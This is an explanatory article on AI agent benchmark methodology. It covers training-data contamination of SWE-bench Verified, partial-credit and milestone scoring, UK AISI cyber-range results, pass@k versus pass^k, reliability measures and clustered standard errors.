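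Cuadron and Gupta gave models the first 40% of a code change and asked for the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 continued 19.2% of the BOBA-Bench changes almost word for word. The GPT, GLM and Kimi models did so for 0.7% to 1.7%, about as often as they matched code written after their training cutoffs, so those matches can be explained without memorization. Opus 5.5 also reproduced 13.8% of older changes from the same projects that aren't in the benchmark, a difference from the benchmark rate that was within the margin of error. It seems to remember the projects in general, and there is no clear sign that it remembers the benchmark changes better.

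### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench came out in 2023 and takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts from an issue, such as a bug report, that the project's developers have already resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. The edit must pass two sets of tests that the agent can't see. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, and check that the edit hasn't broken anything else.

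Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one whose tests required a warning with particular wording, although the issue never mentioned a warning. OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 tasks, with three developers on each, and discarded the 68.3% in which at least one reviewer found a serious flaw. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 196 should take a developer less than 15 minutes, and 45 should take more than an hour. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original.

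OpenAI warned at the time that models had probably seen the tasks, since the projects are public. Some leaks don't involve training. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a manual check from 2024 in which 32.67% of successful fixes had the solution in the issue or its comments. An agent with open web access can also look up the fixes, and one in *MemDev-Bench* (2026) solved 93.3% of 344 tasks, often this way.

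### The February 2026 audit

For the audit that led OpenAI to drop SWE-bench Verified, at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Another team rechecked every problem the engineers reported. Together, the reviewers found 82 faulty tasks, 59.4% of those reviewed.

In 49 of the 138 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow because they required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, one issue in a tool called pylint is a request for diagrams that use Python's type hints. The tests import a function named get_annotation that the issue doesn't mention, so a correct solution with a different function name fails. In another 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the description. In an example from the maths library SymPy, the original developers fixed three bugs at once.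 The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Seven more tasks had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the hardest tasks. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, and tests that reject correct solutions are probably much rarer among those.

OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for contamination. For each task, GPT-5 questioned the model being tested. GPT-5 had the full solution and up to 15 turns to get the model to reveal what it remembered, and it could adapt its approach to the replies. One judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the solution away. People then reviewed those cases. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some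 tasks. Opus 4.5, for instance, quoted a code comment word for word.

Even these examples are less exact than they look. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 reproduced the precise fix for a bug in the login code of Django, a tool for building websites, but it put the right lines in the wrong place. The real fix looks for the username in a second location, then rejects the login if there still isn't one. GPT-5.2's version rejects the login before looking there, which would have introduced a new bug: valid logins would fail on sites whose own code passes the login name under another label, such as "email". The remembered lines still show that GPT-5.2 had seen the fix.

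### When a leaked fix meets a faulty test

Faulty tests lower scores and leaked solutions raise them, but the two errors don't simply cancel out, because a faulty test can favour a model that has seen the solution. A model working only from the description of the pylint task fails unless it happens to choose the name get_annotation, while a model that has seen the fix passes because it knows the name.

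OpenAI saw signs of this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, also from Django, requires a parameter named edit_only that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django added the parameter around version 4.1.

Suppose two models are equally good and both solve 355 of the 418 tasks outside the faulty group. One of them also passes 31 of the faulty tasks because it remembers the fixes, while the other passes none. They score 77.2% and 71.0%. That 6.2-point gap is slightly larger than the six-point rise in the best published score over the six months before the audit.

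Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a score of 93.9%. If all the faulty tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The model failed only about 30 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the faulty ones. It may have memorized the fixes or guessed what the tests required, or the faults may be less serious than the reviewers thought.

Anthropic checked for memorisation by having a Claude model compare every solution with the original fix, according to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the system card. The model looked for signs such as identical code and distinctive comments, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic removed the suspicious tasks from all models' scores and concluded that contamination didn't explain the improvement. This is a better test than showing that a model can recall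 some fixes, because it measures the effect on the score. But it could easily miss a model that remembers only a function's name and writes the rest itself, and on a task with narrow tests, remembering the name may be enough to pass.

### How much leaks raise scores

OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. The audit shows only that models have seen some of the tasks. It doesn't include a count of those tasks or compare scores on remembered tasks with scores on the rest. The 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 unexpectedly solved account for 6.2 points. The model may have solved some of them without remembering the answers, and memory may also have helped on fair tasks, so the true inflation could be smaller or larger. OpenAI still has a good case for dropping the benchmark, because nobody can tell how much of a one-point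 gain is real. The suggested replacement, SWE-bench Pro, showed fewer and milder leaks, though *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes how many of the Pro tasks also needed repair.

Qin and colleagues recalculated base models' scores on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong. The average score fell by 1.3 points for Tencent's Hy3-preview, 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 5.0 for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 and 16.6 for ERNIE-5.5-Flash, which dropped from first place to last.

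ERNIE could have solved many of the leaked questions anyway, so the 16.6 points don't measure how much the leaks inflated its score. The published figures are enough to calculate its score on the questions with no detected leak.

| Benchmark | Questions leaked | Reported score | Score with leaked questions counted as wrong | Accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
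| GSM8K (school maths) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% (six tasks) |

If ERNIE had done as well on the leaked questions as on the others, its GSM8K score would be about five points lower, not 74 points lower. Five points may be an underestimate, since ERNIE could have memorised some of the other questions without writing them out in full. The real inflation is probably between the two figures, and measuring it would require new questions.

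Experiments that contaminate a model on purpose give a cleaner measurement. In the study by Wang and colleagues, training on the test questions raised one small model's scores by an average of about 9 points across six benchmarks.

Spiesberger and colleagues took half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles in story form, and added four reworded versions of each puzzle to a training set of 10,000 examples, a rate they had estimated from Olmo 3's data. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the benchmark than they did after clean training, so leaked questions can raise a model's score even on questions that never leaked.

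The result may not hold for other benchmarks. The reworded puzzles made up one in twenty of the training examples, while no versions of MuSR turned up in Olmo 3's real data. Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one kind lowered the scores. With MBPP, accuracy rose by 7 points on the unseen half and by 12 on HumanEval, which looks more like learning to program than memorizing a test.

The best evidence for current agents on long tasks comes from BOBA-Bench, where an agent carries out a chain of 20 coding requests on the same project. Cuadron and Gupta compared each model's results on projects whose code it could reproduce with its results on the rest. Claude Opus 5 completed 8.9 points more of the chains on projects it could reproduce, and Opus 4.8 completed 10.6 points more, while Opus 5.5 did 4.6 points worse and Fable 5 did 7.2 points worse. None of these differences is statistically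 significant.

One reason may be that models don't use everything they remember. When Opus 5.5 was given the beginnings of the code changes, it could reproduce 27 of them exactly, but its own solutions to the same requests contained on average only 20% of the lines in those changes. Each request also builds on code the agent wrote earlier, so a remembered fix may no longer fit.

However, the margins of error are wide. The interval for Opus 5 runs from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 21.9. The deliberate contamination raised small models' scores by roughly 10 points, and Opus 5.5 is the only one of the four models whose interval excludes a gain of that size.

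## Full marks, partial credit and milestones

An agent can get very different scores for the same attempt, because benchmarks differ in how much credit they give for incomplete work.

### Ten runs of a five-step job

Suppose an agent has to collect a shop's invoices, add them up, convert the total to euros, fill in a tax form and submit it. Each step depends on the one before. The agent tries the job ten times. In eight runs it fills in the form but never submits it, and in the other two it completes all five steps.

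End-to-end success is the share of runs that finish. If $F$ of $R$ runs finish,

$$E = \frac{F}{R} = \frac{2}{10} = 20\%$$

The shop owner needs this figure, because an unsubmitted form is useless to the tax office. But it doesn't show how the other eight runs went. An agent that found no invoices in those runs would also score 20%.

A tester who wants to know how far the agent gets can treat each step as a milestone. If run $r$ completes $m_r$ of $n$ steps, the mean milestone share is

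$$M = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{m_r}{n} = \frac{8 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 1}{10} = 84\%$$

A milestone share of 84% is a poor guide to how often the agent finishes. A second agent might submit the form in eight of ten runs and stop after collecting the invoices in the other two. It also completes 42 of the 50 steps, for a milestone share of 84%, but its end-to-end success rate is 80%.

An agent can also get a step wrong and carry on, for example by adding up the invoices incorrectly and then converting the wrong total without a mistake. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, has a rule for such cases. Task writers can make one item on the checklist a prerequisite for another, and if the prerequisite fails, the dependent item counts as failed too. The partial score is then

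$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if item $i$ passes and 0 if it doesn't. The agent with the wrong total would get 20%, for collecting the invoices. Without the rule it could get 80%. WebArena-Pro counts a task as a success only when $S = 1$, so partial credit never raises the success rate.

### A bonus for finishing

Some benchmarks combine progress and completion in one number. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a simulated software company with 175 office tasks, such as managing projects, writing code and filling in spreadsheets. Each task has checkpoints worth a certain number of points, and the score for one attempt is

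$$S_{\text{partial}} = 0.5 \cdot \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \cdot S_{\text{full}}$$

where $S_{\text{full}}$ is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. With equal points for each step of the tax job, a run that stops before submitting gets 40% and a finished run gets 100%. The average over the ten runs is 52%. The last step is worth 60 percentage points and each of the others only 10, which gives agents a strong incentive to finish. But 52% is neither the share of runs that succeeded nor the share of the work that the agent did.

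The best agent on TheAgentCompany, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% with partial credit. Together, these figures imply that it earned 48.3% of the available points on average, and about 26% on the tasks it didn't finish. Most of its failures were therefore not near misses like those of the tax agent. The partial-credit score alone wouldn't show this, because an agent that earned 78.6% of the points on average and finished nothing would also score 39.3%. The results date from 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

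Another design sets a pass mark below 100%. *AgencyBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks for agents, grades each task from 0 to 10 and counts it as passed at 60% of the maximum. The tax agent passes all ten runs under that rule, although it submitted only two forms. In a results table, a "pass rate" with such a cut-off looks the same as a rate of end-to-end success.

### Rubric trees

Large projects rarely divide into a few clear steps. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the experiments of 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. Each paper's rubric is a tree. The top node requires the agent to reproduce the paper's main contributions, and the branches below it split this goal into smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these final requirements, called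 leaves.

A grader gives each leaf 1 or 0. The score of every node above is the weighted average of the nodes directly below it,

$$S_{\text{parent}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

and the score of the top node is the agent's score for the paper. The weights $w_i$ reflect how important each part is, which may differ from how hard it is.

The choice of weights can change a score a lot. A rubric for the tax job could have one branch for preparing the form, with four equally weighted steps, and another for submitting it. If the two branches have equal weight, a form that is prepared but not submitted gets 50%, and the ten runs average 60%. If submitting counts three times as much as preparing, they average 40%. If the rubric has no branches and weights all five steps equally, the average is 84% again.

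PaperBench has three kinds of leaf, which check whether the code seems to implement a method correctly, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper's. Matching results would be enough to define a replication, but PaperBench includes the other two kinds so that scores rise gradually as agents improve.

The best agent in the original tests, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. It could have earned that score by meeting about a fifth of the weighted requirements on every paper without fully replicating any. On three of the papers, people with or working towards PhDs in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, and OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. A benchmark that gave credit only for complete replications would probably have given them all zero.

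The researchers also made a cheaper version that grades only the code and never runs it, on which o1 scored 43.4%. A line they fitted to its results converts this to about 25% on the full rubric, so the points for code that looks right are easier to earn than the others. Scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated (0.48), so the cheaper one is a rough guide at best. All these models are now old.

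### Success on one step, given the earlier steps

A milestone share shows how much of a job gets done, but not where runs break down. For that, a tester can divide the number of runs that complete step $j$ by the number that completed the step before:

$$q_j = \frac{N_j}{N_{j-1}}$$

Here $N_0$ is the total number of runs. The tax agent has $q_1$ to $q_4$ equal to 100% and $q_5 = 2/10 = 20\%$, so its end-to-end success rate is the product of all five, 20%. Unlike $p^n$, this product doesn't require the steps to be independent or equally hard.

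| Score | First agent: 8 runs stop after step four, 2 finish | Second agent: 2 runs stop after step one, 8 finish |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end success | 20% | 80% |
| Mean milestone share | 84% | 84% |
| Rubric tree, submission worth half | 60% | 82.5% |
| Half milestone share, half completion | 52% | 82% |
| Pass mark of 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Success on step five, given step four | 20% | 100% |

The first agent ranks higher on the pass mark, although it submits a quarter as many forms as the second. From the step rates, a developer can see that the first agent needs help submitting the form, while the second loses its two runs at the adding-up stage.

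Success rates for individual steps become unreliable late in a long task, because few runs get that far. They also show where a run stopped, which may not be where it went wrong. If the agent filled in last year's form at step four and the check only tested whether a form was completed, the failure would show up at step five.

Testers can also guide an agent through the earlier steps and see whether it manages the last one. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, did this with 40 tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, in which the agent has to find a secret string. They divided tasks into a series of questions, the last of which asks for the string itself, and scored the agents in three ways:

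- **Unguided.** The agent gets the task without the questions and scores 1 or 0.
- **Subtask-guided.** The agent gets the questions in order, and only its answer to the last one counts, as 1 or 0.
- **Subtask.** The agent gets the questions in order and scores the share it answers correctly.

In one run, GPT-4o missed the second of five questions but answered the other four, including the last. Its subtask score was 4/5 and its subtask-guided score was 1. An agent can therefore answer the last question without getting every intermediate one right.

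A different model led on each score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most tasks without guiding questions (17.5%), GPT-4o solved the most with them (also 17.5%), and o1-preview answered the most questions (46.8%) but solved only 10% of the tasks with or without guidance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven tasks without guidance and six with it, but gaps of one or two tasks mean little when each agent has a single attempt. The action limits also differed, with 15 actions allowed on an unguided task and five on each question of a guided one. Guidance also changes what the test measures, because the questions reveal which route to follow.

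### The UK institute's simulated attacks

Cybench's 2024 results are long out of date. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on its own competition-style tasks. No model could solve the expert-level ones before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

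Such tasks test skills separately, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent attacks in a long chain of steps. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per run.

AISI usually gives a model ten runs and reports the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that complete all 32. Dividing the average by 32 gives the mean milestone share. AISI also plots the average against tokens used, with shading from the worst run to the best and lines for the main milestones. Scores were still rising at the 100-million-token limit, so they reflect performance at a particular token budget. For some models, AISI made 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only five beyond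 that, so the smaller sample could explain part of any change in their curves after that point.

Before April 2026 no model had finished The Last Ones, so progress was visible only in the average number of steps completed. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview then averaged 22 and finished three of its ten runs. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished two of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported three of ten for GPT-5.5 and six of ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

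In July, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). It averaged 17 steps and finished once, while GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, averaged 11 steps. The most capable US models averaged 28.5, and the two highest completion rates were six and seven runs out of ten.

According to the published figures, Mythos Preview's ten runs completed about 220 steps in total. The three finished runs account for 96 of those, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each.

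| Model | Release | Average steps, all runs | Finished runs | Average steps, unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | about 18 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 | none | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 | about 15 |

Most of the six-step difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview comes from the three Mythos Preview runs that completed every step. Its failed runs typically got only about two steps further than Opus 4.6.

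An average doesn't show why a model gets stuck. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that the model may have lacked the skill for a particular step or been unable to keep a long plan going. Starting it from a later step would help distinguish these two explanations.

Scoring steps in sequence can also hide a model's abilities. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT sections, and AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was weak with industrial systems. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in three of ten runs.

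AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route, so it would be difficult to divide into milestones beforehand. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards turned off, solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, so the result is somewhat less impressive than a perfect score suggests.

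### Early warning and overstated ability

The best argument for partial credit is that completion rates are almost uninformative until a model is close to success. In a 32-step scenario where every step is equally hard and a run ends at its first failure, a model with a per-step success rate of $p$ finishes a share $p^{32}$ of its runs and completes $p(1-p^{32})/(1-p)$ steps on average.

| Success per step | Average steps completed | Runs that finish |
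|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |

As the success rate per step rises from 80% to 90%, the average number of steps completed more than doubles, but a tester with ten runs would most likely see no finished run at either rate. The average therefore shows progress earlier, as finer scores did for GPT-3's apparently sudden abilities. Opus 4.6 was halfway through The Last Ones when every model's completion rate was still zero.

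The average number of steps completed, however, is a poor predictor of the completion rate. If the steps were equally hard, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 21% of its runs, and one that averaged 22 would finish about 46%. Opus 4.6, which averaged 16, finished none, and the first Mythos Preview, which averaged 22, finished 30%. With only ten runs, either gap could be due to chance, but both would be expected if the later steps are harder than the earlier ones.

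Partial credit overstates ability most when the early steps are easy. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which has a series of milestones for each of its 41 tasks, but it didn't reach the highest milestone on any of them. The strongest models at the time reached it on an average of 20 tasks. Someone who saw only the 32% score might assume that Kimi K3 could complete about a third of the tasks.

Benchmark designers can also unintentionally inflate a milestone share by dividing easy work more finely than hard work. If the tax job's first step were split into six smaller ones, such as opening the folder and listing the files, the same ten runs would score 92% instead of 84%. Weights can correct for this, but then the score depends on someone's judgement about how much each part should count.

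Milestones can also tie a task to one way of solving it. Some of TheAgentCompany's checks depend on the agent's browsing history or sequence of actions, so an agent that gets the right result by another route could lose points. It could even fail the task, because full completion requires passing every checkpoint. Cybench's unguided score avoids this problem because it depends only on the final answer.

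Writing good milestones takes a lot of work. The rubric for each PaperBench paper took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors, and building TheAgentCompany's tasks took about 3,000 hours.

Reporting completion and progress separately, as AISI does, is better than blending them, because readers can't recover either from a single blended score. For a task with steps in a fixed order, evaluators could publish the last step each run completed. The first tax agent's results would be 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5. From these, readers could calculate its end-to-end success, its milestone share and its success rate on every step.

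## Repeated runs and error bars

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, and testers need repeated runs to measure how often it passes. With a single run, a tester would probably have seen the tax agent that submitted its form in two of ten runs fail, and might have concluded that it can't do the job. One time in five, the tester would have seen it pass and concluded that it can.

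### At least once or every time

Let $p$ be the chance that a single run succeeds. Testers summarise $k$ independent runs of the same task in two ways:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task 90% of the time, it has a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight of eight runs and an almost 100% chance of succeeding in at least one. The tax agent succeeds 20% of the time, so its pass^8 is practically zero but its pass@8 is 83%.

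A high pass@k shows that an agent can do a task, which is enough for a programmer who can test every attempt and keep one that works, or for an attacker who needs to break in only once. An airline that gets the same refund request from eight customers needs the right answer all eight times, so it should look for a high pass^k, which shows that people can rely on the agent.

The names look alike, and researchers sometimes mix up the definitions. For example, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) at one point describes pass^k as the fraction of $k$ runs that succeed, which is just the average success rate.

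### Estimates from recorded runs

A tester doesn't know $p$, only that $c$ of $n$ recorded runs succeeded. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, give estimators that are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average over many repetitions of the test:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} \qquad\qquad \widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ runs out of $n$. If six of eight runs succeed, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Raising the observed success rate of 75% to the fourth power instead gives 32%.

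The 32% is too high because it can count the same successful run more than once. The unbiased estimator picks four different runs, so the chance of picking a success falls each time, from 6/8 to 5/7, 4/6 and 3/5. For example, suppose an agent solves a task half the time, so its true pass^2 is 25%, and a tester runs it twice. The tester sees no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. Squaring the observed success rates gives 0%, 25% and 100%, which average 37.5% when weighted by how often each outcome occurs. The unbiased estimates are 0%, 0% and 100%, which average 25% with the same weights.

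An unbiased estimate can still be far off for a single task. If an agent succeeds in eight of eight runs, the estimate of pass^8 is 100%, but an agent with a success rate of 69% would also succeed in all eight about one time in 20. Averaging the estimates over many tasks makes them useful.

### τ-bench and its successors

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer of an online shop or an airline. The agent talks to the customer, looks things up in a database and changes orders or bookings, following the company's written rules. In one task, the customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the rules forbid, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook. The grader checks that the final database matches the only correct outcome and that the agent gave the customer any information the task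 requires.

In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on average. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks, the chance of solving a task in all eight of eight runs, was about 25%. Raising 61% to the eighth power gives only 2%, because that calculation treats every task as equally hard. Testers therefore have to estimate pass^k for each task first and then average the results.

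A faulty grader can also produce a high pass^k. On tasks where the right response is to refuse a refund, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent scores 38% on the airline tasks for any value of $k$, which is higher than GPT-4o's average.

Agents have since improved a lot on this kind of task. Barres and colleagues added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer also has to act, for example by turning off airplane mode. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49% of the new tasks. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a tracker of published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%.

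The newest domain is much harder. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, built 97 banking tasks around 698 documents that describe products, rules and tools. The agent has to find the documents each task requires, about 19 on average, and can't use some tools until it has read about them. The best model at release, GPT-5.2, solved 25.5% of the tasks on average and had a pass^4 of 9.3%. Sierra, the company that develops the benchmark, reports 37.4% and 20.6% for GPT-5.5 in an update, *𝜏-knowledge* (2026).

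The ratio of pass^4 to the average success rate rose from 36% to 55%. *SEATauBench* (2026), an adaptation of τ²-Bench to Southeast Asian languages, uses this kind of ratio to measure robustness. But the ratio also depends on accuracy. On a task with success rate $p$, it is $p^4/p = p^3$, which is 12.5% when $p$ is 50% and 73% when $p$ is 90%.

By December 2026, the average success rate on the banking tasks had passed 50%. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* ranks Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. If the test still has 97 tasks, the gap between first and third place is less than one task.

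### Whether agents are becoming more reliable

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asked whether reliability has kept up with accuracy. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, running each model five times on every task. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

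They used twelve measures in four groups. Consistency covers whether an agent gets the same result each time, takes similar actions in a similar order, and uses similar amounts of time and money. Robustness is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently. Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often an agent breaks rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, and how much harm results.

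For consistency of results, each task gets the score

$$C = (2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, and the researchers corrected it after readers pointed out the mistake. With only five runs, the corrected score is somewhat generous. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but it will average 0.2 because chance produces uneven splits.

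The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide rare but catastrophic failures. The table compares the least and most accurate of the 15 agents, using scores from the researchers' website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
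|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Safety (separate) | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

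The overall score exaggerates the contrast. The weakest agent already scores 0.69, partly because an agent that fails the same tasks every time counts as consistent, and partly because robustness was near its maximum from the start. Predictability nearly doubled. The conclusion holds best for consistency, which hardly differs between the two agents. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can approach a task in more ways. In the CORE-Bench study, by contrast, the more accurate agents were also more consistent.

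The study's set-up may have lowered the newer models' consistency scores. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where they could. Reasoning models don't offer this setting, so they ran with their usual randomness. This gave some of the older models an advantage on consistency unrelated to their reliability in normal use. The study also used only two benchmarks and one scaffold for each.

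Even the best agents are poor at telling which of their attempts failed. In random pairs of one success and one failure, the most accurate agent had been more confident in the success only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A company can't use these confidence ratings to decide which cases a person should check.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that accuracy would be enough to judge a perfect agent, since it would also be perfectly reliable, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect. Suppose two agents both succeed in 60% of runs. If one always solves the same 60% of tasks, its pass^5 is 60%, and its users can learn which tasks to give it. If the other solves each task 60% of the time, its pass^5 is 8%.

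### Why a thousand runs can count as a hundred

Repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence about an agent's general ability. Suppose a tester runs 100 tasks ten times each, and the agent always passes half of the tasks and always fails the other half. Putting all 1,000 runs into the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. But the last nine runs of each task only repeated the result of the first, so the effective sample size is 100 and the right standard error is 5 points.

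Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which correct for this kind of repetition. A cluster is a group of results that belong together, such as all runs of one task. The tester subtracts the overall average from each run's result (1 or 0) and adds up these differences within each cluster. If $D_c$ is the sum for cluster $c$ and $n$ is the total number of runs, then

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

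If the runs of a task tend to succeed or fail together, their differences from the average add up instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows. In the example, every run differs from the average by 0.5, and all ten runs of a task differ in the same direction, so $D_c$ is 5 or −5 for every task. The squares of these 100 values add up to 2,500, the square root is 50, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

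DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and Miller found a clustered standard error three times the naive one. The difference comes from asking different questions about the same passage. *evalci* (2026), which describes free software for these calculations, wrongly attributes it to repeated answers to the same question.

Repeating tasks still helps if the agent's results vary from run to run. Miller works through a case in which the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The table applies this case to 100 tasks.

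| Runs per task | Naive standard error | Correct, success rates spread evenly | Correct, half always pass and half always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.9 | 5.0 |

If success rates are evenly spread, four runs of each of the 100 tasks give the same precision as one run of each of 200 tasks, but take twice as many runs. New tasks are therefore a better use of a tester's money if the aim is a precise average, but estimating pass^k still requires repeated runs.

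Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make results more stable. At a lower temperature, a model may always get a question right that it would otherwise answer correctly 60% of the time, and always get one wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly 40% of the time. The differences between runs then disappear, but the differences between questions grow, and more runs can't reduce those.

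Testers who compare two models can gain precision for free by giving both the same tasks. If $r$ is the correlation between the two models' results, the standard error of the gap is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

If each model's score has a standard error of 5 points, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is 7.1 points when their results are uncorrelated and 5 points when the correlation $r$ is 0.5. A 12-point gap would be statistically significant at the 5% level only in the second case.

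### NIST's statistical models

In the example, the standard error of 5 points measures the uncertainty about generalized accuracy, which is how well the agent would do on similar tasks. There is no uncertainty about its accuracy on these 100 tasks (benchmark accuracy), because another round of runs would give exactly 50%. The naive standard error of 1.6 points is wrong for both.

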